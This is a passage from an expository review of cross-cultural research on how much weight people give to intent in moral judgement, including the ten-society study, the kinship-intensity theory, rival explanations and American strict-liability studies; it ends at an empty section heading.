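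In *Religion and the Morality of Mentality*, Cohen and Rozin (2001) compared Jewish and Protestant students in the United States across four studies, each with 98 to 196 participants. In the best-known story, Mr B., a married man, consciously entertains thoughts of an affair with a colleague but does not act on them. The two groups agreed in condemning immoral behaviour, but Protestants judged people more harshly than Jewish students did for immoral thoughts. In the fourth study, the groups' opinions of Mr B. differed by 0.71 standard deviations.

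In *Morality of Mentality and Culture*, Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2025) repeated that study with 833 people in five countries and found a gap of 0.66 between American Jews and Protestants. They also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that immoral thoughts are as bad as immoral actions.

| | United States | Other country |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | 1.90 | 2.63 (Israel) |
| Protestants | 3.16 | 4.07 (Brazil) |
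| Catholics | 2.62 | 2.55 (Ireland) |
| No religion | 1.90 | 2.75 (China) |

Americans of every religious affiliation except Catholicism agreed less than their counterparts elsewhere, and these differences remained after controlling for sex, education and religiosity. More collectivist participants agreed more, which fits poorly with the idea that people in collectivist societies care mainly about outward behaviour.

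The differences in how people judged Mr B. himself are less certain. Most of the differences between countries disappeared after the same controls, and the individual questions in that measure didn't work the same way in every group. The story is also weak evidence of how readily people excuse accidents, since Mr B. has bad thoughts but harms nobody.

Laurin and Plaks (2014) studied accidents more directly, in three studies of religion and punishment. American Protestants and Indian Hindus read about J.G., who wants to inherit his uncle's money and kills him with a car. J.G. runs his uncle down on purpose in one version, and in the other he tries to brake but panics and steps on the accelerator. Both groups judged the deliberate killing harshly. According to Laurin, Protestants were considerably more lenient when the killing was unintentional, while Hindus were only slightly more lenient.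 Participants' degree of orthopraxy accounted for the whole difference.

In another of the three studies, the researchers prompted people to focus on either actions or thoughts. Those who focused on actions judged the unintentional killer more harshly. A similar prompt had no detectable effect on how Yasawans judged accidents.

J.G. wants his uncle dead in both versions of the story. Protestants were more lenient than Hindus when he hit the wrong pedal, though they should have been especially hard on him even then if they simply cared more about wicked thoughts. They seem to have cared more about what he was trying to do with the car than about what he wished for.

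### Having a goal and controlling the act

Plaks, Fortune and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, distinguished two parts of intent. Distal intent means having the larger goal in mind during the act, and proximal intent means carrying out the physical act with awareness and control.

The first study compared 203 students in China with 156 in Canada, using a story about Barbara, who plans to poison her husband. The versions differ in whether she is thinking about killing him when he dies and whether she controls the act that kills him. The second study, conducted online, compared 224 South Asians with 69 North Americans, using a similar story about Alex, who wants to kill his former girlfriend. Both studies combined ratings of responsibility, blame, intentionality and how negatively people should judge the killer, on a scale from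 0 to 5 in the first study and 0 to 6 in the second.

| At the moment of death | Chinese | Canadians | South Asians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in mind, act controlled | 4.10 | 4.74 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Goal in mind, act not controlled | 3.61 | 4.38 | 4.10 | 4.61 |
| Mind elsewhere, act controlled | 4.19 | 3.73 | 4.25 | 3.52 |
| Mind elsewhere, act not controlled | 2.50 | 3.70 | 3.86 | 3.38 |
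| Drop from first row to fourth | 1.60 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 1.77 |

The second and third rows support the researchers' main claim that North Americans give more weight to the goal, while Chinese and South Asians give more to control over the act. Two people could agree that intent matters but disagree about which killer is worse, because they are thinking of different parts of intent.

The last row comes closer to measuring how much lack of intent reduces blame, and it shows no common Asian pattern. The drop was half as large among South Asians as among North Americans, which fits the result for Hindus and Protestants, but it was larger among the Chinese than the Canadians. Even in the fourth version of the story, Alex has long wanted his victim dead, so these drops probably understate how much people would excuse an ordinary accident.

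### Honest mistakes, disgusting acts and young children

In *Excuse Validation*, Turri tested how 329 Koreans and Americans judged blameless mistakes. In one story, Shawn checks his speedometer and thinks he is driving at the 60 mph speed limit, but a mechanic has secretly tampered with it and Shawn is driving at 65. Participants in both countries seldom blamed people like Shawn, and about half denied that such people had broken a rule. Americans were slightly more likely than Koreans to say that someone had broken a rule or deserved blame, but the difference was not statistically significant.

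Turri's stories make clear that the person had good reason to think he was following the rule, so participants had little reason to assume he was negligent. The agreement between Koreans and Americans may not extend to mistakes that a more careful person would have avoided. People may also excuse speeding by five miles per hour more readily than causing a death.

Kupfer and colleagues report that in Iran, Sojoudi and Kupfer found that intent mattered as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones, even though purity is an important moral value there. Earlier studies had found that intent mattered less for disgusting acts, but the difference disappeared in later work that gave participants matching information about intent. Kupfer and colleagues point out that seeing one person stab another would horrify us whether or not it was deliberate, yet we would judge the two cases very differently.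 Similarly, an act could disgust us whether or not it was deliberate, while our moral judgment of it still depended on intent. The Iranian result compares two kinds of act, so it doesn't show whether Iranians excuse accidents more or less than other people do.

Research with children gives some reason to doubt that judging by intent is specifically Western. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment and moral behavior*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2020) showed puppet plays to 197 German and Chinese children aged three and five. One puppet did something good or bad to another, with or without meaning harm, and the second puppet was either kind or nasty. The children judged what the first puppet had done and handed out stickers. Chinese children took intention into account at three, but German children did so only at five. If Western parents teach their children to consider intent, as Saxe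 describes, Chinese children must learn to do so in some other way, at least as early.

### How large the differences are

In the robbery story, Yokohama residents reduced the sentence for an accident by 2.4 years more than Detroiters did. This difference is only about 0.1 standard deviations, because the test results imply that individual sentences had a standard deviation of about 20 years. By comparison, the effect of intent in the ten-society study was 1.27 standard deviations larger in Los Angeles than on Yasawa.

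The drops that Plaks and colleagues found were about 1.00 standard deviations for the Chinese, 1.13 for the Canadians, 0.86 for the South Asians and 1.54 for the North Americans, based on the spread of answers within each group. The Chinese drop was larger than the Canadian one before this conversion but is smaller after it, because Chinese answers varied more. The comparable figures from the ten-society study ranged from 0.08 on Yasawa to 1.80 in Storozhnitsa. The two studies used different stories and questions, so only large differences between their figures are informative, but none of these four groups came close to ignoring intent as the Yasawans seemed to.

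People in industrial societies generally give intent substantial weight, but so do people in some smaller communities with very different ways of life. The Sursurunga figure of 0.85 is about the same as the figure for South Asians who answered online, and Indo-Fijian villagers judged failed attempts about as severely as North Americans did.

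## Does the strength of kinship ties explain the differences?

Neither wealth nor city life explains well why societies differ in how much weight they give to intent. Curtin and colleagues think kinship intensity matters more, meaning how tightly a society organises marriage, residence, property and duties around kin. Where it is high, any two people who deal with each other usually share many relatives and partners. Curtin and colleagues predict that people there will give intent less weight because they have less reason to work out what others are thinking, though they are just as able to.

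### Why kinship might matter

Someone choosing a partner for a fishing trip or a loan can consider the other man's position, meaning whose son he is, what he owes and who would punish him for cheating, or his character and intentions. People in a village need to know each other's positions anyway to get along, but working out character and intentions takes extra effort. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 10 units and this extra effort takes away 1. In a close-knit village, position alone might predict correctly 95 times in 100, and considering character and intentions too might raise this to 96. That gain is worth only 0.1 units, less than the effort takes away. In a city of strangers, the same effort might raise the figure from 60 to 80, a gain of 2 units. Curtin and colleagues point out that even a man inclined to steal may be a reliable partner if he is surrounded by people he and his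 partner both depend on.

This theory is difficult to apply to the experiments, because the narrator told participants what the man intended and they did not have to work it out. It can therefore explain the results only if participants carried over a habit from daily life. Some evidence suggests that using an intention takes effort even when it is known. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments in which distracted participants still recognised that a harm was accidental but judged it more harshly than usual.

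The theory's second argument is that ignoring intent helps keep peace between families. Suppose a man from Clan A kills a man from Clan B. Both clans agree that he did it, but Clan B is sure it was murder and Clan A is sure it was an accident. Everyone nearby is an ally of one clan or the other, so nobody neutral can decide. If custom requires 40 cattle for a murder and 10 for an accident, the clans are 30 cattle apart, and neither can give way without conceding something shameful about its own side. If custom requires 20 cattle for any killing, they only need to agree on who killed him. When one killing in three is a murder, the average payment is the same under both customs, since (40 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 20. The disadvantage of the flat payment is that murderers pay half as much and men who kill by accident pay twice as much.

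This explains why a community might adopt strict liability for killings between clans better than it explains what people said in the ten-society study, where they were speaking to a researcher and had no feud to prevent. Curtin and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who live under such rules come to think less about intentions in general, but the clan example doesn't establish this.

Finally, people may give least weight to the intentions of strangers. Outsiders are harder to understand, and people in societies with intensive kinship distinguish more sharply between relatives and everyone else. Kupfer and colleagues report a similar effect in the United States, where having acted by accident or for a good reason reduced strong partisans' blame less if the wrongdoer supported the other party. But Curtin and colleagues note that the tendency to think less about outsiders' minds can reverse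 when the outsiders are rivals or a threat.

The existing data can't distinguish between these mechanisms because the stories did not vary how the wrongdoer was related to the participant. Researchers could retell the stories on Yasawa with the participant's cousin as the wrongdoer. If Yasawans then excused accidents as readily as Angelenos do, their earlier answers would mainly reflect how they judge strangers. If they still made little allowance for accidents, kinship could explain the difference only by reducing the weight of intent more generally.

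### Measuring kinship intensity

The kinship intensity index combines nine practices:

- extended-family households
- living with or near one spouse's family after marriage
- descent through only the mother's or only the father's side
- marriage between cousins
- polygamy
- land owned by kin groups
- clans
- neighbourhoods divided by kin group
- segmentary lineages, in which branches of a family tree unite against more distant branches

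Each practice keeps relatives together or limits ties to other people. Marrying a cousin, for example, brings in fewer new relatives than marrying an outsider.

An ethnographer from each site described these practices without knowing the purpose of the study. Three coders, who also didn't know the purpose, scored each practice from 0 to 1 and agreed very closely. The index is the average of these scores. The supplement by Curtin and colleagues gives the scores below and an index of natural hazards, in which 0 is about average.

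| Society | Kinship intensity | Natural hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Storozhnitsa | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Shuar | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Tsimane | 0.22 | −1.50 |
| Hadza | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Karo Batak | 0.40 | 1.53 |
| Martu | 0.41 | −0.71 |
| Himba | 0.55 | −0.83 |
| Sursurunga | 0.66 | −0.26 |
| Yasawa | 0.85 | −0.91 |

The two Western societies have the lowest kinship scores and gave intent the most weight, while Yasawa has the highest score and gave intent almost no weight.

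### What the regressions found

Curtin and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the gap in severity between high-intent and low-intent acts changes as kinship intensity rises, allowing for age, sex and each society's general harshness. They measured both severity and kinship in standard deviations. One standard deviation of kinship is about 0.29 on the kinship index, roughly the distance from Storozhnitsa to the Karo Batak or from the Karo Batak to the Sursurunga.

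The first two columns of figures come from their results, and the last two follow by adding or subtracting the change.

| Story | Gap at average kinship | Change per standard deviation | Gap where kinship is one below average | Gap where kinship is one above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.94 | −0.53 | 1.47 | 0.41 |
| Blow to the face | 0.81 | −0.30 | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| Poisoning | 0.60 | −0.22 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
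| Forbidden food | 0.26 | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| All four | 0.66 | −0.30 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

For theft, intent matters more than three times as much at the lower level of kinship as at the higher one. The change is statistically significant for theft, the blow and poisoning, and for all four stories together (95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.22), but not for food.

The gap between judgements of high-intent and low-intent acts narrows because people in societies with more intensive kinship judged low-intent acts more harshly, while their judgements of high-intent acts were no milder. The theory predicts this pattern, but the estimated rise in harshness towards low-intent acts (0.30 per standard deviation) is uncertain, as its interval just includes zero.

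The weak result for food may mean only that people in the societies with the loosest kinship didn't mind what the man ate. Intent may also matter a little less for purity than for harm, so strong kinship ties would have less of an effect to reduce. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) found a small, significant difference of this kind, which earlier work seemed to have ruled out. An earlier null result from an experiment led by Kupfer also became significant once the researchers used a statistical model suited to rating scales.

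Curtin and colleagues then examined self-defence and necessity, using the 147 people who had also judged a deliberate blow without an excuse. At average kinship intensity, people judged the unexcused blow 1.22 standard deviations worse than acts done in self-defence or out of necessity. This difference shrank by 0.28 for each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity (interval 0.17 to 0.39). They conclude that people with more intensive kinship take less account of such reasons.

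That conclusion is doubtful. People in all nine societies accepted both excuses, and those in the two Western ones sometimes even praised the man. Some of the slope may come from that praise rather than from people in the other seven blaming him. A bystander can also see a fire or an attacker without considering what the man believes, so these stories are a poor test of a theory about inferring what others think.

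The main result hardly changed when the researchers removed Los Angeles, controlled for natural hazards or seasonal temperature, or scored traditional kinship practices instead of current ones. The last check is weak, because the coders gave identical scores for past and present in 77 per cent of cases. The result also held for each moral question separately, with a change of −0.20 for badness, −0.19 for punishment and −0.32 for reputation. The change was largest for reputation. On that question, according to Mercier, Yasawans tended to favour the man who had acted deliberately, so their answers to it may have strengthened the overall result.

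### How strong the evidence is

The regression uses 1,279 answers, but kinship intensity varies only between societies, so there are effectively ten cases. The model allows societies to differ in general harshness but assumes that kinship explains all the differences in how much weight they give intent. If something else about Yasawa, such as its opacity norm, also reduces that weight, all 66 Yasawans share it, so their answers are not independent tests of the theory. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

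The pattern also depends heavily on the societies at the two ends. The model predicts a gap of about 0.4 for the Sursurunga, who have the second-highest kinship score, but their actual gap was 0.85, above the sample average of 0.66. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the six societies with scores between 0.20 and 0.55 averaged only about 0.5, so the Sursurunga seem to have given intent more weight than these societies with looser kinship. Only 20 Sursurunga took part, so chance could explain much of this, but the model still fits poorly for one of the two societies with the most intensive kinship.

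The societies at the two ends of the scale also differ in history and region. Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa are the only two Western societies in the study, and Yasawa and the Sursurunga are both in the Pacific, where opacity norms are common. Removing Los Angeles still leaves Storozhnitsa, and Curtin and colleagues report no analysis that excludes both. A more convincing test would compare many societies within one region, or families with different kinship practices within one country.

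Curtin and colleagues' project began as a paper for a graduate course, and they had done some preliminary analysis before they registered their hypothesis. Afterwards, people who did not know the hypothesis recoded the kinship practices, which makes bias in those scores unlikely, but the researchers had already seen some of the answers that the theory was meant to explain.

A separate test using the ethnographic record was inconclusive. Across 38 societies, Curtin and colleagues found that each standard deviation increase in kinship strength, measured by an index of five practices, multiplied the odds of strict liability by 1.40. Strict liability was present in 42 per cent of these societies, and an increase of this size would raise that share to about 50 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.66 to 3.2, so the resulting share could be anywhere from about 32 to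 70 per cent. The presence of clans had a larger estimated effect, multiplying the odds by 4.55, but with an even wider interval of 0.83 to 35.

Curtin and colleagues write that the lack of significant findings "does little to diminish the theory". This is fair, since 38 societies are too few to detect a moderate effect. But the null result also leaves the theory with little support outside the experiment that prompted it.

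They describe the experimental result as a correlation, and acknowledge that the sample is small and that something else about these societies may explain the result. They doubt that schooling is the explanation because, they say, Yasawans and the Sursurunga have more of it than the Hadza and Himba but pay less attention to intent. This argument is sound for Yasawans, but for the Sursurunga it is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.85 and with the lack of any significant overall effect among the Himba.

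### Rival explanations

**Relational mobility** is the amount of choice people have over their friends, partners and associates. It is usually low where kinship is intensive. The argument about choosing partners is about mobility, because people who can't replace their partners gain little from judging their characters, whether or not they are relatives. A remote settlement of unrelated families who cannot easily leave would have low mobility without intensive kinship. Kinship would be the better explanation if people there excused accidents as readily as city dwellers do, and mobility would be if they excused them as little as Yasawans do.

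**Strong social norms** may also explain the differences. *Moral mentalist or behavioralist* reports four studies with 1,339 Chinese and Euro-American participants. The Chinese participants were more likely to endorse strict liability and judged accidental harm more harshly than harmful intent. They were also more lenient towards people who had immoral thoughts but behaved well. In one study, which concerned such people rather than accidents, the perceived strength of society's norms statistically accounted for some of the difference between the two groups. Plaks and colleagues found a smaller difference between Chinese and Canadian students, perhaps because the killers in their scenarios all planned murder.

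Curtin and colleagues could accept this result, because they think intensive kinship produces strict norms, which make behaviour easier to predict. Kinship would then be an indirect cause. But norms can also be strict where kinship is weak, as in an army or a religious order. If recruits from small, scattered families gave less weight to intent after a year of strict discipline, kinship could not explain the change.

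**Material threat** might make people less willing to excuse harm. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which scarcity made moral judgements harsher, and suggest that people in danger may focus on results because mistakes have such serious consequences. The ten-society data don't support this. Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa are more exposed to natural hazards than average and Yasawa is less exposed, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires.

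The hazard index is a crude measure, however. It covers floods, earthquakes, cyclones and droughts within 50 kilometres of each site, but not hunger or violence. It also doesn't account for sound buildings and insurance, which make an earthquake less of a threat. Questioning the same villagers before, during and after a drought would be a better test. Their kinship system would hardly change in a year, so a temporary fall in the intent discount would suggest that threat was the cause.

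**Impartial courts** could remove the problem in the clan example without changing anyone's family. If both clans trust a judge, they can argue about intent and accept the verdict. In a case from the Moroccan Rif in the ethnographic survey, a religious teacher accidentally injured a boy while circumcising him, and the boy died. According to the ethnographer, the teacher would surely have been killed if Abd el Krim, who then ruled the region, had not intervened and set blood money of 500 dollars. The case suggests that a powerful outsider can change the penalty while kinship ties stay the same, but we don't know whether Abd el Krim was lenient because the death was an accident or would have prevented revenge for a murder too.

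Courts can't explain every difference, since the two Fijian communities live under the same national law. Researchers could compare villages with similar clans but different access to a trusted court, ideally before and after one opened. If people excused accidents more once they could take disputes about them to court, while marriage and residence patterns stayed the same, courts would have an effect separate from that of kinship.

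**The medieval Church** may have produced the strong Western emphasis on intent indirectly, by weakening kinship, or directly, through its teaching and its influence on law. Many historians and other scholars argue that the Church broke up Europe's extended kin groups. Curtin and colleagues report wide agreement that, whatever the cause, independent nuclear families were established in much of Western Europe by about 1500. They also cite the legal historian Harold Berman for the view that Western law began to focus on mental states in the Middle Ages.

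Studying Italy's regions, as Curtin and colleagues suggest, could help to separate these possibilities, because the regions differ in kinship intensity but share a national legal system and a largely Catholic history. If people excused accidents less in regions where cousin marriage had been common, kinship would matter in its own right. If the regions did not differ, shared law and religion would be a better explanation. Mobile hunter-gatherers provide the reverse comparison, because they often have wide, loose kinship networks but no history of the medieval Church. The Hadza, one such group, fit the kinship theory poorly, since their kinship score is low but they gave intent little or no weight when judging theft and poisoning.

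### The costs and benefits of considering intent

Kupfer and colleagues offer a broader account that includes several of these explanations. They argue that people everywhere have the same flexible capacity to consider intent, and use it when they expect it to be worthwhile. People first decide how much effort to put into finding out what someone intended. They then decide how much the intention should count, and may emphasise whatever excuses a friend or condemns an enemy. Kinship, mobility and threat matter because they change how worthwhile it is to consider intent.

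On this account, the weight people give to intent depends on the purpose of the judgement. Someone deciding whether to work with a man again needs to know whether he is malicious or unlucky. Someone who can't avoid him may care more about making him careful, and punishing him for every harm, whether or not he intended it, may do that. Observers also consider their own reputations, since audiences differ in how much they admire swift condemnation or fairness.

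The account explains some cases that fit badly with a simple contrast between kin-based and other societies. Among the Turkana, cattle herders in East Africa, people consider whether a man accused of deserting a raid was a coward or had some other motive before they punish him. His motive matters to them because their lives may depend on him in the next raid. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in societies with intensive kinship often manipulate family ties for their own advantage, so others can't fully predict what a man will do from his place in the family tree.

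The account also has so many inputs that a researcher could explain almost any result afterwards by finding a suitable cost or benefit. It seems to conflict with part of the kinship theory, too. Kupfer and colleagues expect people to look harder for excuses when the wrongdoer is a relative, though they say few studies have tested this directly. If they are right, intent might matter a great deal in everyday disputes in a village where nearly everyone is related. Curtin and colleagues' argument about choosing partners implies it would matter little there, because people already know enough about one another.

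An experiment on Yasawa could test the two accounts against each other. A man damages a shared boat, either deliberately or by accident. Some villagers decide how much he should pay, and others decide whether to take him on their next fishing trip. If kinship generally reduces attention to others' mental states, his intention should matter little to either group. If Kupfer and colleagues are right, it should matter much more to the villagers deciding whether to take him fishing.

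## Does the weight of intent vary by society or by situation?

The kinship theory assumes that people in some societies give intent less weight in general. Barrett and Saxe call this the cultural main effect hypothesis and argue against it. In statistics, a main effect is a difference that holds on average across all other conditions. If the hypothesis is right, people who give intent little weight when judging a theft should also give it little weight when judging a poisoning or a blow. Barrett and Saxe think instead that people everywhere consider intent in some situations and disregard it in others, and that these situations are much the same across societies.

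### Will not, should not or cannot

Barrett and Saxe distinguish three versions of the hypothesis, which give different reasons why people in some societies might disregard minds.

In one version, people *will not* consider others' minds because they gain too little from it. Where custom settles most of what people do, their actions may reveal little about their wishes, just as a man who eats rice reveals nothing about his tastes if rice is the only food available. Curtin and colleagues' argument about choosing partners is an example of this version. Barrett and Saxe reply that people who can't choose whom they deal with can still choose how to deal with them. A woman who will never leave her village, for example, has good reason to find out whether her brother-in-law is spiteful or just clumsy.

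In another version, people think they *should not* consider other people's thoughts, because those thoughts are private. This is one way to understand norms about the opacity of mind, though Rumsey's work on the Ku Waru suggests that they may express distrust of what people say about their motives.

In the last version, people *cannot* consider minds when they judge, because they never learned how. Barrett and Saxe compare mindreading to riding a bicycle, which becomes effortless with practice but is impossible for people who have never seen a bicycle. The evidence fits this version worst. Yasawans could say whether a man had acted on purpose, and asking them a few questions about thoughts made them judge failed attempts much more harshly. Sperber, in the discussion under *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, also credits an earlier study led by Barrett with showing that young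 children in several cultures can read minds.

The other two versions rest on opposite assumptions about effort, so an experiment using distraction could distinguish them. Distraction made people harsher on accidents in the research that Kupfer and colleagues describe. If Yasawans don't make the effort to consider minds, distraction should make them no milder towards accidents and perhaps harsher. If they are suppressing a judgement that comes naturally, distraction should make them milder, because suppression takes effort.

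### Who acted, what they did and why others are judging

Barrett and Saxe's own proposal is that the weight of intent depends on three features of the situation.

They expect intent to matter most when the person who caused the harm is competent and has high status, and least when that person is incompetent or when a group is responsible. They cite no study of status. For groups, they cite the sociologist Donald Black, who observed that in twentieth-century American cases, organisations were taking over the family's old role in paying compensation, and that groups were held liable with less regard to intent than individuals were. Collective responsibility is therefore not limited to societies with strong kinship ties.

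Intent should matter less if the act was inherently dangerous or broke a taboo about sex or food. The claim about taboos is doubtful because findings on disgusting acts are mixed.

Intent should matter less when people judge to repair a loss and restore peace, and more when they judge to express outrage. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts disregard intent in accidents and first offences. Relatives and neighbours usually help pay the compensation, but they don't help repeat offenders. Communities hand serious or repeat offenders over to the formal courts, which require evidence of intent. The purpose of judgement changes here within a single society, but so does the seriousness of the offence, so purpose may not be the only reason for the difference.

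### Strict liability in American law and opinion

If the weight of intent depends on the situation, we would expect Americans to disregard it in some cases too. Barrett and Saxe point to strict liability for speeding, injuries by wild animals and accidents in the course of business.

These rules are exceptions. In *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues (2014) trace the dominance of fault in American accident law to an 1850 Massachusetts case. A man using a stick to separate his dog from another it was fighting accidentally hit the other dog's owner in the eye. The court held that he was liable only if he had been at fault. Strict liability survived mainly for wild animals, straying cattle and abnormally dangerous activities. Courts extended it to defective products in the 1960s but had largely retreated by the mid-1980s.

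In *Wrong or Merely Prohibited*, Giffin and Lombrozo (2016) tested whether ordinary Americans make similar exceptions. Each of 396 people read a story about one of eight crimes. Four were strict-liability crimes, such as speeding and selling drugs to minors, and four were similar crimes that require a guilty mind, such as reckless driving and selling drugs in general. The offender either knew the relevant fact, had received wrong information from someone who honestly believed it, or had been deliberately deceived. The table gives the average punishment on a scale from 1 (none) to 7. The discounts are calculated from these averages, assuming people would give a lawful act a 1.

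| | Strict-liability crimes | Crimes requiring a guilty mind |
|---|---|---|
| Offender knew | 3.96 | 4.27 |
| Offender was honestly misinformed | 3.28 | 2.10 |
| Offender was deceived | 2.71 | 2.16 |
| Discount if misinformed | 23% | 66% |
| Discount if deceived | 42% | 65% |

The discount for misinformed offenders differed by 43 percentage points between the two kinds of crime. In McNamara and colleagues' study, the discount for punishment differed by only 12 points between Yasawans and North Americans. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scales and offences, but it supports Barrett and Saxe's view that people in one country can treat intent very differently from one offence to another.

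However, Barrett and Saxe overstate the result when they write that Americans "intuitively ignored intentions" for crimes of this kind, because participants still punished deceived offenders considerably less. Ratings of moral wrongness followed a similar pattern, but chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of crime in those ratings. Turri's participants also seldom blamed the driver with the faulty speedometer.

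The reason for the difference also limits what we can infer from it about other societies. Giffin and Lombrozo argue that strict-liability crimes are wrong partly because a rule forbids them. Driving at 50 miles per hour, for example, is harmless in itself and becomes an offence only where the limit is lower. When participants learned that a technicality had made the act legal, their ratings of its wrongness fell by 0.91 points for strict-liability crimes and 0.50 for the others. *An actor's knowledge and intent are more important in evaluating moral transgressions* reports four further experiments, in which intent mattered less for breaches of conventional rules than of moral ones, partly because conventional rules seemed more arbitrary. A rule against poisoning a well is not arbitrary, so American attitudes to speed limits wouldn't explain a society in which people disregard intent when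 judging a poisoning.

Accidents in the course of business are a closer parallel, because someone gets hurt. Sanders and colleagues asked Americans about a case in which Philip Blair, who owns a building company, injures a cyclist after his tyre hits a spike hidden under leaves. The cyclist's medical bills come to $15,000. The table shows the average share of the bills that participants thought Blair or his company should pay.

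| | On company business | On his own time |
|---|---|---|
| Blair is driving a pickup truck | 46% | 30% |
| Blair is riding a bicycle | 33% | 20% |

Blair was blameless in every version, and hardly any participants thought he had been negligent. Most of those who wanted him to pay something said it was because he had caused the accident. Barrett and Saxe report that liability was higher when he was on business, although in a repeat of the study this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Blair was cycling on his own time, 61 per cent of participants wanted him to pay nothing, so Barrett and Saxe are only partly right that Americans think accident victims should be compensated whether or not anyone intended the harm.

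Another of these experiments supports the claim that the purpose of judgement matters. Blair was careful in some versions and careless in others. Participants made him pay 98 per cent of the bills if he had been careless and 54 per cent if he had been careful, a reduction of 45 per cent. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish, fell from 2.72 to 1.40 on a scale that starts at 1, a reduction of 77 per cent when measured from the bottom of the scale. The same people therefore gave him much more credit for being careful when they were punishing him than when they were compensating the cyclist.

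### A well in a dry country

Barrett and Saxe's point about scarce water implies that a society can judge an accident harshly because its people expect more care. Suppose custom in a dry village forbids putting anything into the only well without asking. When a man pours in insecticide he believes is harmless, his neighbours accept that he meant no harm but think he should have asked. In a town with piped water, people might think he did enough by reading the label.

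Suppose townspeople and villagers both add 6 points of condemnation for a deliberate poisoning. When a man poisons someone unintentionally, the townspeople add 1 point because they consider him slightly careless, so their intent discount is (6 − 1) / 6, or 83 per cent. The villagers add 5 points because they consider him reckless, so their discount is (6 − 5) / 6, or 17 per cent. The low discount makes the villagers seem to ignore his state of mind, but both communities considered what he believed and whether he had good reason to believe it.

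Sanders and colleagues found something similar among Americans. In one experiment, Blair's truck carried either building supplies or toxic solvents, which spilled on the cyclist. On a scale where 1 meant innocent and 3 meant negligent, participants rated the careful Blair 1.11 when he carried building supplies and 1.71 when he carried solvents, even though he had driven the same way and hit the same spike. The researchers suggest that people expect more care from someone carrying dangerous chemicals.

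Standards of care also vary within Western law. Barrett and Saxe note that American courts have disagreed about whether it is negligent to omit a precaution that few people take. According to Kupfer and colleagues, English courts may hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, which a learner can hardly be expected to meet.

It is unknown whether this explains the harsh judgements of the poisoned well in the ten-society study, because Barrett and Saxe offer no data on how scarce water was at each site or how much care people there expected. Researchers could test it by adding to the story that the man first asked an elder and tried the insecticide on his own animals. If people condemned him for carelessness in the original story, they should be much more lenient in this version.

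The explanation is less convincing for Yasawa, because it would have to cover the case of the well and also those of a man who picks up the wrong bag, a man who trips and a man with a mental illness. Yasawans might expect people to take great care in everything they do, which would account for the bag and the stumble. But they would then excuse accidents less than other people do in almost every situation, which would be a cultural main effect, though one produced by high standards rather than by inattention to mental states.

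### What the variance figures can support

Barrett and Saxe also point out that in the ten-society study, the scenario-by-society variance component, 0.64, is about twice as large as the components involving intent. They take this as evidence that context within societies matters much more than differences between them. But this component measures how severely each society judged each act, whatever the man intended, so it is not evidence about the weight of intent.

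The weight of intent varied about as much between societies (variance 0.26) as between stories (0.25). Barrett and colleagues also fitted a model that let this weight vary with the combination of society and story, as it would if people in one place excused mistaken theft but not mistaken poisoning. The variance for these combinations was 0.23. That figure comes from a separate model, so the three are only roughly comparable, but about a third of the variation in the weight of intent seems to come from differences between societies that hold across stories, a third from differences between stories that hold across societies, and a third from particular combinations.

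Even this division depends on which stories and societies the researchers chose to compare, so no study of this kind can settle whether society or situation matters more. Intent made little difference in one of the only four stories, the one about forbidden food. Replacing it with a second story about theft would probably have reduced the variation between stories, and leaving out Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa would probably have reduced the variation between societies.

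Barrett and Saxe have better evidence in the stories about excuses, where judgements varied far more with the man's reason for striking the blow than with how particular societies treated that reason. Together with the American studies, this is a strong case against the idea that some peoples consider minds and others don't, but a weaker case against an average difference between societies. Yasawans may give intent less weight on average than Angelenos do, although both consider it in some situations and not in others. Barrett and Saxe accept that cultural differences exist, but suggest that they arise because certain situations are more common in some places, or because people disagree about what counts as dangerous or careless.

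### The cases side by side

The table brings together the main cases and the purpose for which people were judging.

| People | What they judged | Did intent count? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Storozhnitsa | Theft, poisoning, a blow | A great deal | Opinion of the act, punishment and reputation |
| Yasawans | The same stories | Hardly at all | The same |
| Yasawans, in a later study | Accidents and deliberate harms | Somewhat | Opinion of the act and punishment |
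| Indo-Fijians | The same stories | A great deal | The same |
| Detroit, Yokohama | A shooting during a robbery | Yes, about equally | Punishment |
| Americans | Strict-liability crimes | Less than for other crimes | Punishment |
| Enga | Accidents and first offences | No | Repair |
| Enga | Serious or repeated offences | Yes | Punishment |
| Malagasy villagers | A broken bucket | No for the replacement, yes for any further payment | Repair and punishment |
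| Malagasy villagers | Incest between people unaware they are related | No for the disaster, yes for blame | Averting calamity, opinion of the couple |
| Turkana | Desertion from a raid | Yes | Punishment |
| Suku | Killing | No | Repair |
| Kazakhs | Killing | Yes | Repair |
| Igbo | Killing | In some communities | Punishment and atonement |
| Nivkh | Killing | No | Revenge |

Intent usually counted for more in punishment than in compensation. But the Kazakhs demanded much less compensation for an unpremeditated killing, and the Nivkh took revenge even for pure accidents.

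This pattern complicates comparisons between small and industrial societies. Much of the ethnographic evidence concerns what a killer's family owed or suffered, while most of the evidence from industrial societies concerns punishment or the wrongness of an act. Small societies would therefore seem to care less about intent even if people everywhere thought alike. But this mismatch can't explain why the two Fijian communities differed, because they answered the same questions about very similar stories. Their answers are the best evidence in the table for a difference between societies, although they come from only one pair of communities.

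### A study that could separate the two views

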